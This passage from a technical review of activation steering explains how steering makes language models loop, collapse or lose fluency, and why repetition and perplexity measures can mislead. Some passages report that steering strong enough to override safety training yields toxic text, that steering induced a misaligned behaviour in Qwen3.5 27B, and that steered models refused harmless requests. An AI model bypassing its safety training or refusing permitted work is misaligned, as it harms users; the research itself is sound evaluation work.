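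Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition is concentrated in a small part of the model. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) searches first for the layers and then for the individual features involved in repetition, and deactivates those features to reduce it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence from Hiraoka and Inui of neurons whose activation grows with every cycle of a loop. By contrast, *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared every neuron's activation with a repetition score in two models that write protein sequences, and found a pattern spread across many dimensions rather than a small group of specialised neurons. Text models may differ from protein models, but if repetition is similarly spread out in them, a steering vector could easily disturb it by accident,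 because a long vector in almost any direction would overlap with it somewhat.

### A constant push towards related words

The simplest way steering could cause loops is by raising the scores of words related to the concept at every position. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 0.5 to the raw score, or logit, of the word "bridge" and leaves all other scores unchanged. At strength 8, the score rises by 4. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the odds of "bridge" are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. The table shows the effect at a position where the word's unsteered probability is 1%.

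| Strength | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "bridge" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 8 | 55 | 36% |
| 12 | 403 | 80% |
| 16 | 2,981 | 97% |

The odds of the favored word grow exponentially with steering strength, so a vector can seem harmless over much of its range and then make that word dominate the text within a few more units. A fixed vector also pushes equally hard whether or not the word fits, so the push toward "bridge" is as strong after the tenth mention as before the first.

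This is a better explanation for why related words crowd into the text than for why one word appears ten times in a row. In ordinary English, "bridge" rarely follows "bridge". If the unsteered model gives that immediate repeat a probability of 0.001%, steering at strength 12 raises it to only 0.4%, so something else must make the repeat likely.

The figure of 0.5 per unit is also a simplification, because it assumes the vector goes directly from the steered layer to the output. The layers in between process the altered activations and can amplify the vector's effect, cancel part of it or turn it into a different effect. Normalisation also changes the effect, as described below.

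### Steered words feeding back

The reinforcement that Xu and Yan found could explain why repetition grows even though the steering vector's push stays constant. Suppose that every earlier "bridge" in the text multiplies the odds of another by 1.3. An unsteered model that gives the word a probability of 1% writes it about once in 100 tokens, which raises the probability to 1.3%. At strength 4, the probability starts at 7%, so the model writes the word about seven times in 100 tokens. Those seven occurrences multiply the odds by 6.3 and raise the probability to 32%, so the next 100 tokens will contain the word much more often. This increase comes from the repeated word in the text, since the vector's push has not changed. Real reinforcement is less regular because it depends on the surrounding words and eventually levels off.

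Two studies of other kinds of model suggest that loops grow in this way. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time. The word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. Inserting the word "purple" into a conversation also made the models say it more over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions had a larger effect. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies pruned language models, which have had some of their weights removed. It locates the point where each loop starts and reports that a very small change there can often prevent the loop. The decisive step therefore seems to be entering the loop, and a steered model that keeps producing the same few words has many more chances to do so.

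Neither study involved steering, nor did the experiments by Xu and Yan. It is reasonable to infer that their results apply to steered models, because a steered model has the same weights and processes its own output in the same way. A direct test would be to steer the model until a loop begins and then set the steering strength to zero. If the loop continues, the repeated text is enough to sustain it, and if the model recovers, the loop depends on the steering vector.

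### Activations outside their usual range

Strong steering can also make the activations much larger than any that occurred in training. Most current models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, a step called normalisation. This limits the effect of a long steering vector but also shrinks the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has length 50 and a steering vector at right angles to it has length 10. At strength 8, the added vector has length 80, and the sum has length √(50² + 80²), or about 94. Rescaling the sum to length 1 leaves the components shown here.

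| Strength | Steering component | Original component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 increases the steering component by only about a third, so the push towards related words grows more slowly than in the earlier table. The original component, which holds what the model has computed about the question, the sentence so far and the next word that grammar requires, falls from 0.78 to 0.53. At strength 20, most of the activation is the same at every position, whatever the text. Nearly identical inputs tend to produce nearly identical outputs, which may be enough to cause a loop even when the repeated word is unrelated to the concept.

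*Repetitions are not all alike* cites work by Ivgi and colleagues on unsteered models, which treats repetition as a fallback when a model is uncertain about the next token and finds that smaller models fall back on it more often. Strong steering could create similar uncertainty by drowning out the context, though this is again conjecture.

Braun and colleagues attribute the damage in their steered summaries to activations outside the normal range, but they did not measure the activations. Their closest test was conditional steering. At each token, they measured the activation's position along the line from the average negative training example to the average positive one, and skipped the steering if it was already past the positive average. On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened the target effect. The result is consistent with their explanation, but adding the vector less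 often also puts fewer related words into the text, which could explain the reduced damage too. They ran the test at strength 1, where their summaries do not usually loop, so it provides little evidence about which mechanism causes the severe repetition at higher strengths.

### Invented facts and loops in steered summaries

Braun and colleagues found that as steering strength increased, summaries tended to contain invented facts first, then loops of words related to the steering vector. They tested thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers at strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 documents per setting.

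One example shows early signs of both. An article reported that Finnair, after criticism on social media, had backtracked on its claim that it did not fly over Ukraine. Llama 3.2 1B, steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, wrote in its summary that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. It then used "a great relief for passengers", a phrase that suited the vector, twice, although the output had not collapsed.

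Braun and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade 250 summaries at each strength to check their automatic measures. The steering targeted readability, and positive strengths made the language simpler. The last column gives the share of word pairs in a summary that are distinct, so a lower number means more repetition.

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
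| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The two stages are hard to see in these averages. At strength 1.5, fluency and the variety of word pairs have already fallen a long way, while faithfulness has dropped by only 0.09. Part of this is because simple language repeats more words, but the three measures also fall more or less together at negative strengths. Steering for readability also encourages less invention than steering for sentiment does. The two stages are best understood as the way many individual summaries fail, especially when the target calls for new content, rather than as a fixed sequence that every vector follows.

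Steering towards toxicity caused the worst loops. In Llama 3.1 8B, quality dropped sharply once the strength passed 1, while sentiment steering did less damage, and only at higher strengths. Braun and colleagues suggest that overriding the model's safety training requires steering strong enough to degrade the text. Their experiments combining steering with prompting support this to some extent. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, moderate strengths produced toxic summaries without a complete breakdown, so toxic content alone evidently does not cause loops. But they did not rescale the raw difference of means, so the toxicity vector may have been longer than the others.

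The words a model repeats may help show why it loops. A loop of target words points to the vector's direction, while a loop of short, common words may be a sign of general damage. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B towards toxicity, it repeated an obscenity, as we would expect from a constant push towards related words. When they steered it away from toxicity, the summary filled up with "positive", "supportive" and "generous", which also fits, but the word it repeated most was "and", which has no obvious connection to avoiding toxicity. The speech models, which were not steered, also tended to repeat short, common words such as "of" and "then" when they looped.

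Braun and colleagues report that larger models were consistently more robust to steering. In their most direct figures, Llama 3.2 1B contradicted the source in 10, 4 and 9 of 25 news summaries at sentiment steering strengths of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3, 1 and 4. The larger model made fewer errors, but steering multiplied them at least as much, and a change from 1 to 4 in so small a sample could be chance. These counts also measure contradictions of the source, not repetition. Braun and colleagues think that a large model's extra layers may absorb the disturbance, but they did not test this. Yan found that larger models reinforce repeated tokens more strongly, which taken alone would suggest that they are less robust, so any robustness must have another cause. One possible cause is that the same steering strength is smaller relative to a large model's activations.

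### How much steering different models tolerate

Models of similar size can start giving degenerate answers at very different steering strengths. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards and away from sycophancy at ten strengths from −6 to 30. They added the vector at three neighbouring layers and used greedy decoding with a 512-token limit. An answer counted as degenerate if it had fewer than 20 characters or a repetition test flagged it. The models answered 1,550 questions under each of five ways of handling stored information about the user, and the ranges below span those five conditions.

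| Model | Strengths with at most 20% degenerate answers in every condition | What happened beyond them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Collapse at −6 and from 6 upwards |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | 25–57% degenerate at −6, 18–26% at 6, collapse from 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | Not tested |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | Not tested |

Collapse here means that at least 80% of the answers were degenerate in every condition. The exact strengths at which collapse begins are uncertain because of the gaps between the tested strengths. Mistral collapses between 2.5 and 6 in both directions, and Llama collapses between 6 and 20 in the positive direction. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues examined, every answer from Llama and Mistral at strength 20 was degenerate, but none from Qwen was.

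At strengths of 20 and above, Phi no longer finished most of its answers, and 87 to 92% of them ran into the 512-token limit. At strength 20 the answers were still mostly coherent, with under 2% degenerate. Phi would have scored almost as well as Qwen on a test for repetition alone.

Some of the difference between models may come from how strength is measured. Sharma and colleagues rescaled each vector to a length of 1, so a strength of 6 adds a vector of length 6 in every model, regardless of the size of that model's activations. Applying Raj's relative measure of strength would show how much of the gap between Mistral and Qwen remains. Greedy decoding probably also lowered the breaking points, since it readily produced loops in GPT-2 without steering.

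Units cannot explain why Llama did worse at −6 than at 6, because the two added vectors have the same length and point in opposite directions. The resulting activations can still differ in length. If the unsteered activation has a length of 10 and extends 5 units along the steering direction, adding 6 gives a total length of 14, while subtracting 6 gives 8.7 and reverses the part along the steering direction. Sharma and colleagues did not measure this or compare against a random vector of equal length, so we don't know why the two signs had different effects. Only Llama showed this difference, since Mistral collapsed at both −6 and 6 and the other two models stayed healthy at both. Llama's result is still enough reason not to assume that a strength that is safe in one direction is safe in the other.

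## Detecting repetition and other forms of collapse

The number of answers counted as collapsed depends on the test used to identify them. Most tests begin with simple calculations on the words, because running these on every output takes very little compute. Each formula misses some kinds of damage, and a few also flag good text.

### Measures of repetition

A good example of degenerate repetition comes from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They steered SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, towards the concept "carrot", and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. Two copies of that sentence contain 20 words, but only six different ones: if, you, are, a, carrot and then. The type-token ratio is

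type-token ratio = unique words / all words

which here gives 6/20, or 0.30. A ratio of 1 means that no word occurs twice.

The second common measure looks at n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula as

repeated n-gram fraction = 1 − (unique n-grams / all n-grams)

The carrot text has 20 words and therefore 18 three-word sequences (3-grams). Only eight of these are different, so the repeated fraction is 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. Distinct-n is one minus the repeated fraction, or unique n-grams divided by all n-grams, which here is 0.44. Some researchers pool all the responses before computing distinct-n, so a phrase that occurs once in each of a hundred answers lowers the score. Pooled scores are therefore not comparable with single-response scores.

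Both measures get worse as the loop continues:

| Copies of the sentence | Words | Type-token ratio | Repeated three-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Longer sequences help to distinguish a loop from a topic that keeps coming up. If a 300-word answer mentions the "Golden Gate Bridge" ten times, in different sentences, its type-token ratio is 0.09 lower than if it used 30 different words in those places. The repeated fraction rises by only 0.03 for three-word sequences and not at all for four-word sequences. However, longer sequences miss loops in which one word keeps changing. The phrase "his massive legs, his massive toes, his massive chest" contains no repeated three-word sequence, although its type-token ratio is only 0.56.

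The compression ratio avoids having to choose a value for n:

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so looping text shrinks a great deal. *SPA* (2026), which measures variety in rewritten articles, calculates the compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size, so a lower number means more repetition. Other software inverts the ratio, so a study has to state which version it uses. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that compression captures much the same information as slower measures of n-gram overlap. It recommends reporting compression together with the repetition of long n-grams and a measure of overlap between texts, since the three correlate only weakly with one another. The compression ratio is unreliable on short answers because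 gzip adds at least 18 bytes to every file, which is a lot relative to a one-line reply.

All these measures can give a perfect score to a model that has stopped responding to its prompts. If steering makes a model write the same grammatical paragraph whatever the user asks, no single response looks repetitive. Detecting this requires a comparison between responses to different prompts. Macocco and colleagues use a second model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then average the cosine similarity over all pairs. Self-BLEU does something similar with the wording:

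Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(response, all other responses)

BLEU is an n-gram overlap score, so a higher Self-BLEU means the responses share more phrases. Computing time grows with the square of the number of responses because each is compared with every other, and a thousand responses make 499,500 pairs.

Similarity between responses also rises when steering works as intended, because answers that all mention carrots resemble one another. Macocco and colleagues found that similarity closely followed the judged concept score, partly for this reason and partly because some answers mostly just repeated the concept's name. If prompting brings in as much of the concept as steering does, but the prompted answers are less alike, the shared topic does not explain all the similarity among the steered answers.

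| Measure | Detects | Overlooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-token ratio | A few words dominating the text | Gibberish, long repeated paragraphs |
| Repeated n-grams, distinct-n | Phrases and sentences repeated word for word | Loops that change a word each time, gibberish |
| Compression ratio | Repeated strings of any length, including punctuation and layout | Gibberish, damage in very short answers |
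| Similarity between responses | The same answer to different prompts | Answers that each loop on a different word |

### Length, legitimate repetition and late loops

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even if the quality stays the same, because common words such as "the" and "of" recur and new words become rarer. A good 100-word answer might contain 70 different words (a ratio of 0.70), and a good 400-word answer might contain 190 (0.48). If steering shortened the average answer from 400 words to 100, readers could mistake the higher ratio for a large improvement in vocabulary.

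The usual remedy is to compute the ratio in a window of fixed length, slide the window along the text one word at a time, and average:

moving-average ratio = (ratio in window 1 + … + ratio in window m) / m

Published window sizes vary widely. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026) uses 500 words for a large body of scripture, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) uses 100 to accommodate shorter texts, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses 25. Ratios computed with different window sizes are not comparable. A 500-word window is longer than most chatbot answers, so 50 or 100 words is more practical for steering studies.

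Another measure, MTLD, counts how many words it takes for the type-token ratio to fall to 0.72, then starts counting again from the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches over one forward and one backward pass through the text. The two-copy carrot text scores 10. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applies MTLD to simulated patients, leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient because MTLD is unstable on short texts.

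*SPA* handles length more bluntly, by discarding texts under 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100. That works for comparing rewritten articles, but in a steering study it would discard near-empty answers, which are a form of collapse, and remove any loop that begins after the first 100 words.

Late loops are also hard to detect even when nothing is cut, because the good text before them dilutes the score. Suppose a 400-word answer has 300 sound words with no repeated three-word sequence, then repeats the carrot sentence ten times. The repeated fraction is 0.23 over the whole answer but 0.92 over the last 100 words. A moving average has the same weakness, since most of its windows cover the good part, so it is better to record the score of the worst window in each response.

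The worst window alone can miss a loop that is longer than the window. If a model writes the same 150-word paragraph three times, every 100-word window may look normal, while the repeated fraction over the whole response is 0.67. Computing both measures catches long loops as well as those that fit within a window.

Good text can also be repetitive. Code reuses statements, recipes often start many lines with the same verb, and songs have choruses. A 200-word song that includes a 40-word chorus three times has a repeated fraction of about 0.38, well above the 0.23 of the damaged answer with the late loop, so no single threshold over the whole response could pass the song and reject that answer. The experimenter can set separate thresholds for prompts that ask for code or verse, or check how much repetition the unsteered model produced on the same prompt.

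### Kinds of collapse

Two steering vectors may break the same share of answers in different ways, and the kind of damage affects which test will detect it. Most of the examples below come from *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model continues a sea story by Joseph Conrad.

| Kind | Example | Suitable test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word loop | "sailors sailors sailors sailors" | Type-token ratio in the worst window |
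| Phrase loop | "Soft breeze blows across the deck of the launch", many times over | Repeated three-word sequences |
| Template loop | "his massive legs", "his massive toes", "his massive chest" | Type-token ratio, then a judge |
| Gibberish | "clingeth tao wreckage loshnin ship" | Share of words missing from a dictionary |
| Near-empty text | A blank reply or a few stray characters | Length |

Gibberish is the hardest of these to catch with repetition measures. Every word in the example is different, so its type-token ratio is 1 and its repeated fraction is 0, the best possible scores. Wei and colleagues looked for gibberish by checking words against a standard English word list and the vocabulary of the novella. They also searched for near-misspellings of the characters' names. A dictionary check has to allow some unlisted words, because sound answers contain names, technical terms and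 foreign words.

Wei and colleagues also count two failures that can occur even when the language is sound. In narrative drift, the story leaves its setting, as in a passage where the chief mate trudges through snowdrifts. In assistant behaviour, the model drops the story and addresses the user, apologises for its writing or refuses a request that nobody made. A steered chatbot can fail in the same ways by changing the subject or refusing a harmless question. These irrelevant or unhelpful answers belong in a separate column, because counting them as collapse would hide whether steering had damaged the language or changed the behaviour. A stock refusal is easy to find by measuring the similarity between responses, because the model uses nearly the same words each time.

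An answer that reaches the token limit may be looping, or it may be a sound answer that needed more room. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) instructs its fluency judge to reserve the lowest score for broken text, including text that loops, and not to penalise a response for where it stops.

### Counting collapsed responses

The threshold for each measure should come from unsteered outputs. The experimenter runs the unsteered model on the tuning prompts, computes the measure for every response, and sets the threshold to flag, say, the worst 1% (four responses out of 400). The same threshold then applies to every arm on the test prompts. This accounts for how repetitive the model normally is and gives an approximate false alarm rate. Four measures with a 1% threshold each may together flag up to 4% of unsteered responses, so the report should always give the percentage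 of unsteered responses flagged next to the percentage of steered ones.

Thresholds from other studies are only a rough guide. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, short answers with a repeated fraction above 0.2 for three-word sequences were usually visibly damaged. The song above would exceed that threshold, and the answer with the late loop would only just exceed it.

Setting a threshold this way assumes that the unsteered model rarely collapses. If a tenth of its answers loop, a threshold at the worst 1% will miss most of them. A simple check is to read the most repetitive unsteered responses before setting the threshold. Human text can provide another reference, although it may differ from normal model text. Wei and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to recognise degenerate passages. When its only examples of good writing were clean passages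 by the model, it classified 70% of Conrad's own prose as degenerate. They fixed this by adding Conrad's paragraphs to the good examples.

An evaluation should report the share of collapsed responses beside the average quality score, because very different sets of responses can have the same average. On the fluency scale that Yang and colleagues use, an average of 1.6 out of 2 could mean that 40% of the answers are slightly awkward and score 1 while the rest score 2, or that 80% score 2 and 20% are unreadable and score 0. A developer might accept the first model but not the second.

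A count of zero also needs an error bar. If none of n independent responses collapses, then at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 responses and nearly 5% for 64.

The last step is to read a sample of the responses, with steered and unsteered ones mixed and unlabelled. Half might come from the flagged responses, especially those close to the threshold, and half from the rest. This shows how often the test wrongly flags a good list or poem, and what kinds of collapse it misses. If 50 randomly chosen unflagged responses are all sound, then probably fewer than 6% of all unflagged responses have collapsed.

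An LLM judge can read thousands of responses this way, provided its instructions distinguish a recurring theme from a loop. Wei and colleagues tell their judge that waves, wind and darkness recur naturally in a sea story, and that only repeated words, phrases or sentence templates count as a fault. For steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge, the equivalent instruction would be that frequent mentions of the bridge are not a loop. The judge should also be able to overturn an automatic flag. In the Typhoon study, the judge first decides whether a passage is degenerate. In a second step, it identifies the kind of damage and can withdraw its first verdict.

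### Collapse in a self-feeding story

Wei and colleagues' experiment was part of an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct continues Conrad's *Typhoon* endlessly. The model starts from the novella's opening paragraph and then continues from its own output, with the last ten passages as context in the installation and up to 100 in the experiments. It generates up to 150 tokens at a time. One of the researchers, a literary artist, rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and these ratings set the target for each new passage. The steering vector is the difference of means between the calm and the stormy paragraphs.

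Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged about 9,500 passages for each of four methods:

| Method | How it follows the target | Passages judged degenerate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | It has no target | 50% |
| Prompting | An instruction describes the wind and sea | 44% |
| Static steering | The model writes one passage at a preset layer and strength | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | The model writes eight steered passages, and a probe picks the one closest to the target | 58% |

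Static steering therefore raised the rate by 15 percentage points, and adaptive steering raised it by 8. The unsteered rate of 50% is a poor guide to how often Llama fails in ordinary use, because here the model's input includes its own earlier mistakes. In a separate test without intervention, 82% of new passages were clean when the previous ten were clean, compared with only 28% when the previous ten were all degenerate. On the longest runs, of 8,464 passages, 79% to 92% of the text was degenerate both without steering and with adaptive steering.

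The overall rates also combine different problems. Narrative drift was common under every method, including no steering. Incoherent language, the problem closest to what steering researchers would call collapse, increased most under static steering. Assistant behaviour appeared almost only under the two steered methods. All four methods used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which may have prevented some loops.

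The judge's labels were not fully reliable either. Wei and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the examples they selected to train their probes, and it rejected 62 of 500 passages labelled incoherent and 140 of 501 that had passed as clean. The samples were not random, so these counts do not give an error rate for the table, but differences of a few points between methods deserve little weight.

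A detector can also reduce collapse by rejecting a bad passage and having the model try again. After contexts that contained at least two degenerate passages, allowing up to eight attempts raised the share of clean continuations by about 15 percentage points. Adding a vector meant to steer the model away from degeneration did not raise it further. In a paired comparison, every arm needs the same number of attempts and the same repetition penalty.

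### When collapse distorts other scores

Steering metrics can count a broken answer as a success. The carrot text gets a high concept score because a judge that looks only for the concept will find it in every sentence. Classifiers of behaviour have the same problem. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) compared five versions of a steering method on Gemma 2 9B, using a classifier to measure how often the answers showed the target behaviour. Two versions scored 95% and 99%, while the other three scored 89% or 90%. When Pham and colleagues read the answers, they found that the two highest-scoring versions often produced degenerate text that repeated words or phrases near the end, so choosing by classifier score alone would have meant choosing the most damaged outputs.

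A probe that reads the steered activations can be even more misleading. Wei and colleagues steered the model away from degeneration and measured the result with both a probe and a judge that read the text. By the probe's measure, strong steering in the middle layers worked on every kind of starting passage, but the judge rated the steered text as worse. For continuations of degenerate passages, the judge rated 83% as clean without steering, 78% when the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation, and 10% when it was half as long. The vector probably moves the activations in a direction the probe classifies as good writing, whatever words the model produces. A measure of success should therefore use the text, preferably scored by a model other than the steered one.

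Collapse can also make a behaviour seem to disappear. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B with a vector that produced an unwanted behaviour. They counted an answer only if it showed the behaviour and a judge gave it more than 50 out of 100 for coherence. The measured rate rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Average coherence fell from 94 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence test. The measured rate at that strength could not have exceeded 1.3%, even if every answer had shown the behaviour. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as a return to safe behaviour.

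The same rise and fall occurs with harmless concepts. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the concept score rose with steering strength and then dropped, because the model began writing strings such as "E E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower. A low concept score can therefore mean that steering was too weak or far too strong.

To avoid ambiguity about how often the behaviour occurs, a report can give three shares: readable answers that show the behaviour, readable answers that do not, and collapsed answers. If these are 30%, 20% and 50%, the behaviour occurs in 30% of all answers but in 60% of the readable ones. The 60% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the behaviour would occur if every answer had stayed coherent, because the prompts that still gave readable answers under strong steering may be those on which the vector had least effect.

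Missing scores can also hide collapse. When Wei and colleagues searched for suitable steering strengths, their coherence judge declined to rate any outputs from some of the strongest settings, and they excluded those settings from selection. An analysis that skips missing ratings would leave out the worst answers and keep the rest. For example, if a judge declines to rate 20 collapsed answers out of 100 and the other 80 average 1.9 for fluency, the reported average is 1.9. Scoring the 20 as zero lowers it to 1.52.

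## Measuring fluency

A response can pass every test for collapse and still be clumsy or ungrammatical. Steering studies usually check for this damage with perplexity, which takes little compute, or with a score from an LLM judge. Perplexity is a poor measure of fluency, and an LLM judge's score depends heavily on the instructions the judge is given.

### Perplexity and the scoring model

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, known as the scoring model. This model reads the finished text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the N tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

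perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The minimum is 1, which means the model predicted every token with certainty. Some papers report log-perplexity, which is the average negative log-probability per token, without the exponential.

The steered model can score its own text with the steering vector still applied. This score measures how much probability the model assigned to what it wrote. A model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to the repeated text, so its score can improve as the text gets worse.

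Using the unsteered model as the scorer measures how far the text departs from what that model would have written. If the steered model samples from its full distribution at temperature 1, then

average log-perplexity = steered model's entropy + divergence from the unsteered model

When the unsteered model scores steered text, the log-perplexity is the sum of entropy and divergence. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is under the steered model's own probabilities, and divergence measures how much less predictable it is under the unsteered model's. Suppose unsteered text has a log-perplexity of 2.3, which is a perplexity of 10. Steering makes the model more repetitive, which lowers its entropy to 1.0, and changes its wording, which adds a divergence of 1.3. The sum is again 2.3, so the perplexity is still 10 although the text is very different. If the steered model scored the same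 text, the perplexity would be 2.7.

The third option is to score the text with an outside model. Macocco and colleagues use OLMo 2 13B because they do not know in advance how steering changes a model's own probabilities. An outside model also doesn't automatically favor the unsteered arm, as the unsteered model does when it scores its own output. But an outside model still assigns higher probability to some styles of text than others, and perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable, partly because the models divide text into tokens differently.

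The target effect itself may also raise perplexity, whether the unsteered model or an outside model scores the text. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about a blocked sink is unexpected even if the sentence is fluent. The prompted arm helps check for this. If its answers mention the bridge as often as the steered answers but have lower perplexity, the topic alone does not explain the steered answers' higher perplexity.

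The experimenter also has to decide whether to include the user's prompt in the scoring model's input. Including it makes irrelevant text harder to predict, so the measure partly reflects relevance. Without it, the first few words are hard to predict, which raises the perplexity of short answers. Either choice works if it is the same for every arm, but the input should leave out the prompted arm's extra instruction.

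### Why low perplexity can mean bad text

A loop in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost the best possible score. Original writing scores much worse. A five-token phrase with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 6.1. Without the token with a probability of 0.02, the perplexity would be 3.6.

Macocco and colleagues give real examples, all scored by OLMo 2 13B:

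| Text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text scores best, and a grammatical question scores worst. Macocco and colleagues explain that "carrot" is an unusual word after "sound of the", and that one surprising word strongly affects the score of such a short text.

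A loop can improve the score of a damaged answer. If a sound answer of 300 tokens has a perplexity of 10 and the model then adds 100 loop tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the perplexity of the whole answer falls to 5.7. Gibberish raises perplexity, so the two kinds of damage can cancel out. Suppose unsteered answers have a perplexity of 14, and steering turns half of them into loops with a perplexity of 2 and half into gibberish with a perplexity of 98. Averaging the log-perplexities gives 14 again, so the steered model appears undamaged, whereas averaging the perplexities themselves gives 50.

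In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) examine more generally whether perplexity picks out the model that makes better predictions. In one task, a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. They prove that if a transformer of a common type copies some endless string correctly and with near certainty at every length, there are long strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity stays close to zero. Each of these strings differs by a single digit from one it copies correctly, and log-perplexity stays low because the penalty for the wrong digit is averaged over the whole string. Tests on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with more noise in Gemma.

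The same averaging hides isolated faults in ordinary text. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum of negative log probabilities. This doubles the perplexity of a 10-token answer but raises that of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.7%.

Perplexity also punishes confident mistakes severely. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, always with confidence c in its answer, Veličković and colleagues use

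log-perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, so the less accurate model has the better (lower) perplexity. In one experiment, a transformer learned to tell whether a string of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones. At familiar lengths, perplexity tended to fall as accuracy rose during training, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

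These results are about correct predictions, not fluent writing. They are still a reason to be careful with steered text, because it may be as unfamiliar to the scoring model as the longer strings were to that transformer.

### A rise from 13.98 to 16.05

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a typical report of perplexity in *VISPA*. Their system steers a Llama model towards values such as karma, honour and security, and has it write a separate comment on the user's question for each relevant value. Steering raised perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05, which they describe as minimal degradation. This means that the geometric mean probability of a token fell from 7.2% to 6.2%.

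It is hard to tell whether this change is minimal. Zheng and colleagues give no error bars for the figures and do not name the scoring model where they report them. The increase could come from awkward grammar, but words about karma would also raise perplexity without making the text less fluent.

Their other measurements suggest that repetition may have lowered the steered score. The default method had a repetition rate of 17.3% and a gibberish rate of 0.7%. If 17.3% of the comments were loops with a perplexity of 2, and all comments had the same length, the rest would need a perplexity of about 25 for the overall figure to be 16.05. This is only an illustration, since the repetition rate may count something other than looping comments. The table of these rates has no unsteered row, so it does not show how much of the repetition came from steering.

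A single perplexity score also does not show differences between steering vectors. In the breakdown by value, gibberish rates ranged from 0% for spirituality to 11.8% for truthfulness.

### Perplexity and word variety against judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues tested how well perplexity and several other measures that take little compute agree with an LLM judge. Their eight models were the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The 60 target concepts were ten categories, such as vegetable and sport, and five members of each, such as carrot and golf.

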